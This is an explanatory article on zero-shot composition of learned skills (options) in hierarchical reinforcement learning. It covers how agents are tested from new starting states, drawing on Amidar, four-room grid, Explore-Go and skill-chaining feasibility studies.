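# Zero-shot composition of learned skills in reinforcement learning, and how to test generalisation to new starting states

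## What is an option, and what does "zero-shot" reuse mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent, such as a program that plays a video game or the controller of a robot arm, acts in an environment, occasionally receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Much of the field's research tests an agent in the same environment it trained in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting policies often do badly when that environment changes even slightly.

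Hierarchical reinforcement learning offers one way to reduce this brittleness. The agent learns a library of skills instead of learning every task as one long sequence of small movements. Each skill is a sub-policy that pursues one limited goal, such as opening a door, and that the agent can call as a unit. With a good library, the agent should be able to reach a familiar goal from a new starting state by running old skills in a new order, with no further training, which is called zero-shot composition. Claims that an agent can do this are hard to interpret, partly because "zero-shot" has several meanings in the literature, and partly because researchers disagree about what an agent may receive before the test begins.

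### States, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Experience usually comes in episodes, and the state in which an episode begins is called its start.

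A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes delayed reward count for less by multiplying it once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the twelfth step is worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, at the first step. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act optimally without planning ahead, by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

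Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then shifts its old estimate by a fraction α of the error:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Value therefore spreads backwards from the goal through the states the agent visits, and a lookup table of Q-values holds nothing useful about states it hasn't visited.

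*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the game's screen as input. A DQN agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. It stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random draws from it. According to *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), this helps because mixing old and recent experience breaks up the correlation between successive steps, and because rare events contribute to more than one update. The agent also computes the target in the formula above from an older copy of the network, which it refreshes only periodically. Unlike a table, the network outputs Q-values even for states the agent has never seen. These estimates may be good or badly wrong, since training corrects only the estimates for states in the buffer.

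DQN in this form is a flat agent, meaning it chooses only primitive actions, such as "left" or "jump", and has no skills to call. A goal-conditioned DQN is also flat, but takes the goal as an extra input so that one network can serve many goals. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) compares both with its skill-learning agent, AgentOWL. Its plain DQN learns a separate policy for each goal, while its goal-conditioned DQN shares weights across goals and appends to the input a learned vector that identifies the goal. Sharing weights can help when the routes to two goals overlap, but it does not by itself widen the set of starting states from which the agent has practised.

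### Skills as options

The standard formal version of a skill is the option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined it by three components:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may begin;
- a policy π, which chooses actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

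In their example, an option for opening a door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, a termination condition that is met when the door is open, and an initiation set that contains only states with a door present. A primitive action can be treated as an option that always ends after one step. To compose options a and b, the agent runs a until it ends and then runs b until it ends. If a ends in a state outside b's initiation set, b does not run.

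New starting states cause problems for that last clause, which is also the part of the definition that later work most often drops. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a field overview, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often let an option begin anywhere. AgentOWL's options have no initiation set either: each is a policy plus a goal, and reaching the goal ends the option. But an option can be allowed to start in a state from which it fails. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) separates the states where a skill is permitted from those where it succeeds. It describes how an agent will call the skill where it fails if the permitted set is too wide, and miss calls that would have worked if the set is much too narrow.

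Most hierarchical agents run their options by call-and-return. A high-level policy selects an option, which controls every action until it terminates, and then the high-level policy chooses again. This reduces the number of high-level decisions, but an agent that selects the wrong option is stuck with it until it ends. Many systems therefore add a time limit. Sutton and colleagues also analysed interruption, in which the agent drops an option as soon as it expects more reward from switching. With fixed options and accurate values, interrupting never does worse than waiting for the option to end.

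Options do not fit the ordinary MDP, which advances one step per decision. One option may last three steps and the next forty, so a reward two decisions away has no fixed discount. A semi-Markov decision process, or SMDP, is the generalisation in which a decision may take a variable amount of time. Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP together with any fixed set of options, each run to its end, is an SMDP. The argument is short. Where an option ends, how long it takes and how much reward it collects depend only on the option and the state in which it began, and an SMDP requires nothing more. Q-learning then carries over with one change. If option o begins in s, runs for k steps, collects discounted reward r and ends in s′, the update is

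Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where the maximum now runs over the options available in s′.

That theorem requires the options to be fixed. While a skill is still being trained, calling it from the same state leads to different places at different times, so the high-level policy has to learn from outcomes that keep changing. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had this problem when training AgentOWL, and handled it by discarding training episodes in which an immature skill had run. Freezing the skills removes the problem. The theorem's guarantee is also limited, because the best policy over a set of options is only the best that those options allow.

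### A four-room example

Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. They wrote eight hallway options by hand, two for each room, each taking the agent from anywhere in the room to one of its two doorways. With the goal in a doorway, planning with these options gave every cell an accurate value after two rounds of computation, while planning with single moves extended accurate values by one cell per round. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could no longer solve the task, because they stop only at doorways.

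A hand-written option that works from every cell of its room makes a new start easy. The problem becomes interesting when the agent has to learn its skills, and when every training episode begins in the same cell, marked S on this map:

```
+---------+---------+
| S       |       N |
|         n         |
|         |         |
+----w----+----e----+
|         |         |
|         s         |
| M       |       G |
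+---------+---------+
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and moves always succeed. It has learned five skills, one for each doorway (n, e, s and w) and one for the goal G. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching G. Two routes from S to G are equally short, at 22 steps. Suppose the goal skill learned the route through n and e.

Now suppose an episode begins at N. The goal skill's usual route crosses this room from n to e without coming near the far corner, so we assume the skill fails there. We also assume that the agent explored the room more thoroughly while learning the skill for doorway e, so that skill works from every cell in the room. The agent can then reach G by running the doorway skill for six steps and the goal skill for six more. The hand-off, the moment when one skill ends and the next begins, happens at e, which is on the goal skill's usual route. An agent choosing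 among skills has 25 ordered pairs to consider, while a flat agent choosing among moves has about 17 million sequences of twelve, of which exactly 100 end at G. The right first choice has a value of 0.31 whether the agent chooses among skills or moves.

Two skills can realistically perform equally well from S but differently from N. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents in a four-room grid and varied how long they explored. Longer exploration barely changed their training scores, but it increased the share of reachable states from which they acted optimally.

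M is a harder start. The skill for doorway w always ends as the agent enters the doorway from above, so it was never trained in the room below. The skill for s crosses only the upper part of that room. If none of the five skills works at M, no ordering of them will help, and the agent needs something new, such as a return skill from M to S.

### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

In zero-shot policy transfer, the conditions of the episode change between training and test. Kirk and colleagues describe those conditions by a context, a variable that stays constant within an episode and determines the level, the task or the start. The experimenter divides the contexts into a training set and a test set. The agent learns on the training set within a fixed budget and is scored by its expected return on the test set, without any data from the test instances or further training in them. In Procgen, a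 suite of video games with computer-generated levels, an agent conventionally trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range of levels. Weltevrede and colleagues applied the same definition to starts, the case of training at S and testing at N. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent chooses its actions, so it may use its memory of the episode so far or plan with a frozen model learned entirely in training.

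Zero-shot reinforcement learning is a different problem with a similar name, in which the reward changes. The agent first learns about its environment without any reward related to the later tasks. It is then given an arbitrary reward function and must act well immediately, "with no additional planning or learning" (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023, *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*). Most skill libraries don't meet this standard because, as they note, each new task requires training a controller to combine the skills. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) explain that planning is excluded because a planner can produce behaviour that the agent's learned representation did not already contain. They acknowledge that the boundary is blurred, since it is unclear how long an agent may search among stored policies before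 the search stops being zero-shot. Their formal definition varies only the reward and holds everything else fixed, including the distribution of starting states, so an agent could pass every such test and still fail when started at N.

Zero-shot composition uses frozen skills in a new sequence. In a robotics example from *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026), experimenters closed a door in a robot's way while it was aligning a block. The system compared the expected effects of its skills with what it observed, detected that its plan no longer applied, and called a planner, which put the door-opening skill first. In MaestroMotif, by Klissarov and colleagues, a language model writes code that selects among trained skills in the game NetHack. The recombined skills clearly outperformed agents trained specifically on each task. Neither system would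 count as zero-shot reinforcement learning, because each constructs a new plan at test time.

Composition and policy transfer overlap in practice. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* tests the skills by moving an object while keeping the sequence of skills the same, and tests composition by skipping or reordering steps. But reordering the steps also makes a skill start in states where it has never started before. The chain from N tests both composition and transfer, because the agent has to find the right order and the doorway skill has to work from an unfamiliar corner.

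### What stays frozen and what the agent receives

The table gives the strict version of each meaning.

| At test time | Zero-shot policy transfer | Zero-shot reinforcement learning | Zero-shot composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill weights | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| Policy that selects skills | Frozen, but may react to the episode so far | Follows from the new reward by a simple computation | May be new, if a planner or a program supplies it without training |
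| World model | Allowed if learned in training | No planning with it | Allowed if learned in training |
| New skills | None learned from the test conditions | None | None |
| New data | None | Only a description of the reward | None |

Published claims often relax one of the conditions in these rows, and the same success rate then supports a different conclusion. Suppose an agent reaches G from N every time. If it trained only from S, with no further training or other changes, both its skills and its way of choosing among them generalised to the new start. If the researchers froze the skills but trained the high-level policy from N, the skills generalised, but the agent had to learn how to chain them from there. This may still take less training than learning the whole route from scratch, but it is ordinary learning that starts from useful skills.

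An agent can also use new data without changing any of its weights. In *Experience-Guided Initiation Search for Learned Skills in Skill Composition*, Li, Zhao and Yu (2026) deploy frozen robot skills in new environments and use a limited number of trials there to find configurations from which the skills work reliably. They fairly describe this as a way to reduce the effort of deployment. In the four rooms, this would mean trying the goal skill from various cells near N before the test. A success rate measured after such trials does not measure how the agent would have performed on its first attempt.

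Adding a skill changes the claim most. If an agent at the new start M learns a return skill, it can walk to the original start S and run the goal skill with its weights unchanged since training. The goal skill has not generalised to M, because it still begins at S. The agent used all its experience of M to learn the return skill, and that experience counts as data from the test conditions under Kirk and colleagues' rule. Piriyakulkij and colleagues use "zero-shot" in this looser sense for AgentOWL's new start in the Atari game Private Eye, where the agent reached its old goals after learning an option that led back to the original start.

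## What counts as a new starting state, and how do trained agents cope with one?

An agent that started every training episode at S on the four-room map may have crossed N many times without ever starting there. It may never have visited M, although M was reachable. If someone moves a doorway before the test, the agent faces a map it could not have encountered during training. Researchers have called all three cases new starting states, but each requires different abilities from the agent.

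### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted states by how a trained agent could come across them:

- On-policy states are those the agent encounters when it follows its learned policy from its usual start.
- Off-policy states are those it doesn't encounter that way, but that some other policy would reach from the same start.
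- Unreachable states are valid states of the environment that no policy reaches from that start.

For the goal skill on the four-room map, doorway e is on-policy and N is off-policy. A map with a moved doorway is unreachable, because no action moves a doorway. Requiring states to be valid excludes those such as a screen of random pixels, which nobody expects an agent to handle.

They then defined what it means to do well in a state s. Let v̂(s) be the agent's own estimate of the return it will collect from s, v_π(s) the return its policy really collects, and v\*(s) the best possible return. The agent does well if

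|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v_π(s) < β

for some small δ and β. The first condition requires the agent to predict its own return accurately, and the second requires it to act almost optimally. An agent that meets both in all on-policy states has high repetition performance. For off-policy states the name is interpolation, and for unreachable states it is extrapolation. (In those two cases the conditions use Q-values and must hold for every action.) The usual practice of testing an agent exactly where it trained measures only repetition.

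A lookup table of Q-values can pass the first two tests. With enough exploration, the agent visits every off-policy state, and the table's entries for those states converge on the right values. But the table can't be used to infer the value of one state from another, so most people would not say that it generalises. It fails only the extrapolation test, which is why Witty and colleagues focus on unreachable states.

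This argument is weaker for large problems. An agent that plays a game from screen images will visit only a tiny share of the off-policy states during training, so it has to generalise to the rest, and a table would fail there too. Witty and colleagues do have a practical reason for their preference. Someone who receives a trained agent without its training records can't tell which off-policy states it has visited, but can be sure it hasn't visited an unreachable one.

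### The Amidar experiment

Witty and colleagues tried these definitions on Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks along a grid of 88 line segments, earns points the first time it covers each one, and must avoid five enemies. The player and enemies start in the same positions every game. The researchers wrote their own version of the game, Intervenidar, whose contents they could edit. They trained a DQN with several standard improvements on this version until its reward levelled off, after about 50 million actions.

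The off-policy states were made in three ways. In the random-action test, the agent played for 100 to 900 steps, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then resumed normal play from the state it had reached. For human starts, it took over partway through a recorded human game. For agent swaps, it took over from another agent with different training or a different network.

The unreachable states were made by editing the game before play began. Each edit removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already covered, or put the player on a random free tile away from the enemies.

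A random player start counts as unreachable even though the player could have walked to that tile during training. By the time it arrived, the enemies would have moved and some segments would have been covered, and the state includes both. N would also be unreachable if the agent on the four-room map could see a clock, because training from S never puts the agent at N at time zero.

The trained agent did worst after random player starts and pre-covered segments. It mostly stood still, and often the episode ended before it had covered a single segment. In one example, covering one segment in advance cut its reward by a factor of ten, even though this put it closer to finishing the level.

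Witty and colleagues checked whether the edited starts were inherently harder by training a separate benchmark agent on each type of edit. The agent trained on random player starts earned 90% of what the original agent earned from the normal start, so those starts were not inherently hard. The figures were 94% for an added segment, 77% for pre-covered segments and 74% for a moved enemy. With enemies removed, the benchmark agent earned only 14%. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so that agent's training probably went wrong, and the check is uninformative for that edit.

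The original agent also overestimated its future reward in the off-policy and unreachable states, whereas its errors from the normal start were small and averaged about zero. Larger overestimates went with lower actual reward. This is a problem for any agent that uses Q-values to choose actions or skills, because those values may be high at a new start even when the agent will perform badly from there.

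Witty and colleagues tried several changes to training. Stopping earlier helped slightly, and halving the size of the fully connected layers helped more. Beginning every training episode with 50 random actions helped most, nearly doubling the agent's reward on human starts and on all the edited games. The benefit extended to unreachable states, even though random actions can only produce reachable ones.

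### No-op starts, human starts and sticky actions

Atari researchers were already varying the start for another reason. An emulated Atari game is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same game. Without variation, an agent can score highly by memorising one good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen, as *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes. This was less of a problem on the original console. Hausknecht and Stone explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that many games used a random-number generator that advanced once per frame, even on the title screen. The generator always began from the same value, but people take varying amounts of time to start playing, so each game came out differently.

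One common fix is the no-op start, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of steps before it starts playing. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) gives the usual range as 0 to 30, which allows at most 31 different starts in a deterministic game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out that no-op starts and human starts both leave the game deterministic once play begins. It instead recommends sticky actions, where at every step the game has some probability of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating its previous action. This pushes the agent off its usual route throughout the episode.

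| Method | Where the new states come from | Random after the start? |
|---|---|---|
| No-op start | Waiting before play | No |
| Random-action start | Random moves at the opening or mid-game | No |
| Human start | A person's recorded game | No |
| Agent swap | Another agent's game | No |
| Sticky actions | Accidental repeats during play | Yes |
| Simulator edit | Changes to objects or positions | No |

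All of these except simulator edits produce only states that the agent could have reached in training. Sticky actions are now the standard method, but not every version of the software uses them. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gymnasium library of test environments, lists a 25% chance of repeating the previous action in versions v0 and v5 of its Atari games and zero in v4. A high score on v4 may therefore come from memorised actions. In its *Environment Specifications*, the foundation urges researchers to keep the default randomness and report the setting they used.

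Sticky actions make memorising harder, but when an agent is both trained and tested with them, its score measures robustness to a kind of disruption it has already trained on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered Atari games, most of which they had designed to be easier. The agents had trained with 25% sticky actions for 200 million frames. In one altered game, the cars that the player has to dodge stand still. In another, the shields in Space Invaders are shifted one or three pixels to the right.

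All the algorithms they tested lost performance overall. IMPALA, which held up best among the agents that learn from the screen, still averaged above expert human level across the altered games, but its performance fell by more than half on 10 of 15 games. Human players with 10 to 15 minutes of practice improved on 13 of the same 15. Some of these changes alter the rules as well as the start, so the experiment covers more than new starting states. But it suggests that the weakness Witty and colleagues found in 2018 is not limited to Amidar or to DQN, and that training with sticky actions does not fix it.

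### Reachable starts

Weltevrede and colleagues (2023) treated the easier case separately. They call a state reachable if some sequence of actions has a non-zero probability of leading to it from at least one training start. A reachable start is a test start that meets this condition.

If an agent could have reached a state in training, it could also have reached any state that follows. An episode that starts in a reachable state therefore contains only reachable states. This means that a policy that is optimal in every reachable state will achieve the best possible return from any reachable start, whether the policy is a neural network or a lookup table.

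Where the agent may begin also affects what it should learn in training. If it will always begin at S, it gains nothing by learning what to do far from its best route, and doing so may use up some of the network's capacity. But if it may begin elsewhere, its success can depend on knowing what to do in those states.

No real agent is optimal everywhere, so Weltevrede and colleagues tested whether getting closer to that ideal helps. Their grid had four rooms of three by three cells, and the agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. It trained from 40 starts, which differed in the agent's position and direction and in the locations of the goal and doorways. The researchers compared five exploration schedules, in which the probability of a random action fell steadily over the first 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 training steps, or over all 500,000. They trained 100 agents on each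 schedule, using different random seeds.

The reachable test set had 40 new starts. Each kept the doorways and the goal of a training start and changed only the agent's position and direction. The unreachable set used the same 40 starts but changed the doorways to a layout that the agent had never seen. Agents that explored for longer scored better on both sets. The optimality argument predicts the improvement on the reachable set but not the one on the unreachable set.

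The same study found that part of the benefit of exploration came from the network's early layers. The researchers froze these layers in agents that had explored a lot or a little, then retrained only the last layer on narrow experience from the agents' usual routes. The agents that had explored more still generalised better. Exploration had evidently improved how the network represented the maze, and this improvement remained after the narrow retraining.

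The effect also depended on what the agent kept practising. When the researchers doubled the training time, test scores began to fall after exploration ended, as routine experience filled more of the replay buffer. Sampling evenly across the different state-action pairs in the buffer prevented this decline, since rare pairs then came up as often as common ones.

Being reachable is a weak requirement, however. For example, a lock with four buttons might open only after one particular sequence of 20 presses. The open lock is a reachable state, but random pressing will produce the right sequence about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, so an agent may well finish training without having seen the lock open.

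*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a more practical test in BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions. The researchers first ran a pretrained policy 100 times on each map and noted which rooms it entered. They then started the fine-tuned agent from ten random positions in each of those rooms and measured how often it succeeded on its first attempt. The pretrained policy could therefore reach every room tested, though it may never have stood on the exact starting cell.

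One state can be reachable from another even if the reverse is not true. Suppose an agent trained at the bottom of a cliff that it can jump down but not climb. A start at the top is unreachable, yet the agent only has to find the edge and jump to be back in familiar states. Weltevrede and colleagues set such cases aside, but they matter for return skills. A working return skill shows that the old start is reachable from the new one, but not that the agent could have reached the new start during training. The return option that AgentOWL learned in Private Eye therefore does not show, on its own, whether the new start was reachable.

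### Why agents fail off their usual route

Agents do badly from reachable starts partly because they have too little experience, and partly because they can learn false rules from their own success. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call the second problem policy confounding and illustrate it with a simple maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but it can remember it. It then has to walk to the far end and enter the goal of the same colour. It gets a reward of 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

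One good solution is to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. An agent that always does this no longer needs to remember the signal, because it can identify the right goal from its location. The rule "if on the upper path, go to green" is correct as long as the agent keeps choosing its path this way.

Suau and colleagues trained agents on this maze with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that learns mainly from what its current policy does. They then tested the agents with a patch of ice in the middle that made them slip from one path to the other. The agents could no longer pick the right goal. They could have crossed between the paths in the original maze too, so the ice only took them to places they could already reach, but it broke the link between location and signal that their own policy had created.

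*Breaking Habits* (2025) calls the missing ability out-of-trajectory generalisation, which means coping with different routes through the same environment. Starting the agent somewhere new is another way to test for it. The problem also appears outside toy mazes. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) trained agents to fly through racetracks marked by gates, and those trained on a single track seemed to memorise one trajectory. Adding a gate along the path one of them already flew made it crash. Another agent crashed on a different track after turning right at the first corner, because that had been correct in training.

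### Practising from more places

Practising from a wider range of states should prevent the false rules that narrow practice can create. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to explain why exploring reachable states also helps with unreachable ones. In its example, an agent has to get to the centre of a small cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting point and background colour. On the best routes, each colour always goes with the same action, so the agent can learn to respond to the colour and ignore its position. This fails when the background has a new colour. If the agent also practises from the other positions in each task, the colour no longer predicts the right action, and the agent has to learn to use its position instead.

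Their method, also called Explore-Go, adds a phase of exploration to the beginning of every training episode:

1. Draw a random number of steps between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. Explore for that many steps, ignoring the task's rewards.
3. Treat the resulting state as the start of the episode, and let the agent attempt the task as usual.
4. Train the agent only on what happened after the exploration phase.

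This is close to the 50 random opening actions that Witty and colleagues used in 2018. The main additions are the variable length, the exclusion of the exploration data, and the option of a separate agent that seeks out unfamiliar states and can get further than random moves. There is no exploration phase at test time.

On the coloured grid, PPO with Explore-Go learned more slowly than plain PPO but did much better on new colours. On Procgen's 16 games, test scores over five seeds looked better in three games, slightly worse in two, and not clearly different in the other 11. Weltevrede and colleagues suspected that their exploration agent was not finding starts that were different enough. Starting positions may also be a small part of what varies between Procgen levels.

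In a follow-up, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) give a reason for leaving out the exploration data. They argue that visiting more states helps only partly if the agent learns the wrong values for them. Q-learning bases each estimate on the next state's estimate, so errors persist when an exploring agent passes through a state once without trying what its own policy would do there. Under Explore-Go, the agent attempts the task from the unfamiliar state and learns how well its policy does from there.

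The researchers tested this in a four-room environment with 200 training tasks and 200 unreachable test tasks, where they could calculate the correct values. An agent that kept exploring throughout training covered more of the environment than one using Explore-Go, but its values were less accurate and it did worse on the test tasks. Explore-Go also improved results in ViZDoom, where the agent navigates a maze from a first-person view. They acknowledge that these experiments do not fully separate the effect of accurate values from that of wider coverage. Most of the tasks also involve reaching a particular place or position, and one would expect varied starts to help most with tasks of that kind.

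In the group's next paper, *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) looked at how to improve generalisation after training. They began with a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go. In the four-room environment, this agent scored 0.92 on its training tasks and 0.74 on held-out ones, a generalisation gap of 0.18. They then trained ten new networks to copy the agent's policy (distillation) and averaged their outputs. When the copies learned from runs that began at many extra starting states, the ensemble did significantly better than the original agent on the held-out tasks. Collecting the extra runs took about 12% more environment steps, all in the training tasks.

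The extra starts apparently don't need careful selection. In a second experiment, the copies had to control a robot arm whose shoulder could be in different places around a target. A single copy trained only on data from the original starting poses scored 0.39 on the test. Adding poses chosen to match the symmetry of the task raised this to 0.48, and adding random poses instead raised it to 0.49. Either addition closed only a small part of the gap to the training scores, which were over 1.1.

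Wider training can also make an agent worse at a task it would otherwise have specialised in. In the 2026 racing experiments, an agent trained to handle many tracks could fly ones it had never seen, but it was 14.5% slower than specialist agents trained on the track being flown. The loss of speed may be worthwhile in a deployed system, but for an experiment it means that a specialist's excellent training score is a poor guide to how it will do from a new start.

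### What "new" can mean

The simplest kind of new starting state is an unvisited one, which the agent could have reached during training but never did, as may be true of M on the four-room map. More exploration can solve the problem completely by making the state familiar.

A rarely visited start is different because the agent has some experience of it. The agent may still fail there because it has only passed through without attempting the task, or because it learned the right response early in training and later lost it. In the 2023 experiments, test scores fell after exploration ended, which fits the second explanation. In such cases, training on the same experience more often can help without further exploration.

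Both labels depend on when two states count as the same. On a grid, the experimenter can count visits to each cell. In a video game, almost every exact screen is new, so counting identical screens would label nearly every state unvisited. Witty and colleagues used a graded measure in Amidar, comparing the activity in the network's last layer at each test start with its activity in training. The agent tended to do worse the further a start was from anything it had seen. This measures how unfamiliar a start is to that particular network, so the result might differ for another network.

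Exploration cannot make an unreachable start familiar, though wider practice helps indirectly by improving the network's representation. The term is broad, however. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues show that if the agent can observe everything that affects the task, any change of task can be rewritten as a change of starting state, so even a new maze with a new goal counts as a new start. But coping with a new position in a known maze is much easier than coping with a new maze, so an experimenter who reports success from new starting states needs to specify what differed between the starts.

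Finally, a start can be a new combination of familiar features. In the random player starts in Amidar, the agent had seen the tile, the enemies' opening positions and the empty board before, but never all together. Such a start is reachable if the agent could have produced the combination, and unreachable otherwise. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) studied unreachable combinations and found that a Q-network gave them roughly the same values as familiar ones. The paper interprets this as a sign of memorising. More exploration could not have fixed this, because the training environment never contained those combinations.

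A library of skills might also have an advantage in new combinations. A skill for opening a door can work in an unfamiliar room if it depends only on the door, but it will fail if it came to rely on something else that was always in the room during training.

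## When does a chain of skills succeed from a new start?

A chain can fail from a new start even if each of its skills is reliable. The first skill may not work there, or it may reach its goal but end in a state from which the next skill can't continue. Klissarov and colleagues call solutions to subtasks modular if an agent can reuse them without considering how they work internally. Skills aren't modular in this sense if the success of one depends on how the previous one reached its goal.

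A chain succeeds only if the start lies in the first skill's initiation set and each skill ends inside the initiation set of the next. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) turned this condition into a test that an agent can apply to a plan before running it.

### Checking a plan with sets

A plan here is a fixed sequence of options, o₁ to oₙ, that the agent will run from some state in a set Z. To test a single start, Z contains only that state. The test needs each option's initiation set I and its image. The image Im(X, o) is the set of all states in which option o might end if it begins somewhere in X. The agent then works through the plan:

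1. Check that Z lies entirely inside I₁, the initiation set of o₁.
2. Compute Z₁ = Im(Z, o₁), the states in which o₁ might leave the agent.
3. Check that Z₁ lies entirely inside I₂.
4. Continue in the same way to the end of the plan.

With Z₀ = Z and Zᵢ = Im(Zᵢ₋₁, oᵢ), the plan is feasible, meaning certain to run to its end, if and only if

Zᵢ₋₁ ⊆ Iᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as a dummy option that does nothing and can begin only in a goal state. Checking that a chain reaches the goal is then the same as checking that one option ends where the next can begin.

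On the four-room map, the plan "doorway e, then goal" passes both checks from N. The plan "doorway w, then goal" passes the first check from S but presumably fails the second, because the goal skill was never trained at w. Every plan from M fails the first check.

The test counts a plan as infeasible even if nine of a skill's ten possible end states lie inside the next skill's initiation set. This causes trouble when the agent has to learn the sets from data, as Konidaris and colleagues show in a simulated playroom where an agent moves a hand, an eye and a marker over various objects. The skill that moves the hand to an object stops within 0.05 units of it, and the skill that uses the object requires the hand to be within 0.05 units, so the two can be chained. But when the agent learned these ranges from examples, it placed one boundary for the green button at about 0.046, and an error that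 small is enough for the test to reject a plan that works.

### Skills that end in the same place

Computing an image can be arbitrarily hard, because in the worst case every starting state leads to its own unrelated end state and the agent would need a list of every end state. Konidaris and colleagues avoid this with subgoal options, which drive the agent to the same small set of states wherever they begin. Whether one subgoal option can follow another then depends only on the pair. With five subgoal options, the agent can check all 25 ordered pairs once and store the results as a graph, with an arrow from one option to another if the second can always follow the first. The agent can then plan by searching for a path through the graph.

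Skills are easiest to chain from a new start when their end states don't depend on where they began. The only new thing to check is whether the first skill works from the new start. Once it has finished, the agent is in the same state as it would have been from the old start, so everything it knows about the rest of the chain still applies. If the end states do depend on the start, a new start can cause a failure at the third or fourth hand-off between skills, which the agent can't predict from its experience with the old start.

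A skill's end state can vary with its starting state without breaking the chain. A hand that approaches a red button from the left will stop slightly to the left of centre, but it can still press the button. Konidaris and colleagues call this the weak subgoal condition, under which a skill's starting state may affect where it ends but not which skills can follow. Under the strong condition, the set of possible end states is the same from every start. Some skills fail both conditions but can be split into skills that pass. For example, "Walk through the door you are facing" leads to different rooms depending on the door, so the agent can treat it as a separate skill for each door.

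Most skills change only a few features of the state, so a new start may differ from the old one in a feature that the first skill never changes. Suppose doorway e has a door that was always open in training but is locked in the new episode. A skill that walks to the middle of the room will still end at the usual spot, but the next skill will fail if it has to go through that doorway. A skill cancels out the effect of a new start only if it resets every feature that later skills depend on, which may include more than position.

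### How failures add up

Real skills rarely succeed with certainty, so Konidaris and colleagues also give a probabilistic version of the test. It replaces the set Z with a probability distribution over starts, and each yes-or-no check with a probability. Write eᵢ for the event that the agent is able to execute the i-th option. For skills whose initiation sets contain exactly the states from which they succeed, this amounts to success. The probability of completing the plan is

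P(e₁ | Z) × P(e₂ | Z, e₁) × … × P(eₙ | Z, e₁, …, eₙ₋₁).

After each step, the agent works out a probability distribution over where it might be, given that every step so far has succeeded, and uses it to calculate the next factor.

Suppose a chain has five skills, each of which succeeds 95% of the time from the states it trained on. If every hand-off leaves the agent in such a state, the chain succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Now suppose each of the four hand-offs has a one-in-five chance of leaving the agent in a state from which the next skill always fails. The probability falls to 0.95⁵ × 0.8⁴, or about 32%. Testing each skill separately from its own training starts would still give 95% for all five.

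A long chain of skills succeeds often only if each skill is very reliable. Konidaris and colleagues built a computer game in which the shortest plan to fetch a treasure and return takes 42 options, or roughly 3,800 primitive actions. If each skill independently succeeded 95% of the time, a chain of that length would succeed about 12% of the time. At 99% per skill, it would succeed about 66% of the time.

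These calculations assume independence, meaning that a skill's chance of success is the same however the earlier part of the chain went. The assumption fails when something about the start persists. Suppose a robot's gripper is misaligned in a fifth of all episodes and stays misaligned, ruining every hand-off. Researchers who tested each hand-off separately would find the same failure rate of one in five. But the failures all fall in the same episodes, so the chain succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.77, or 62%, instead of the 32% calculated under independence.

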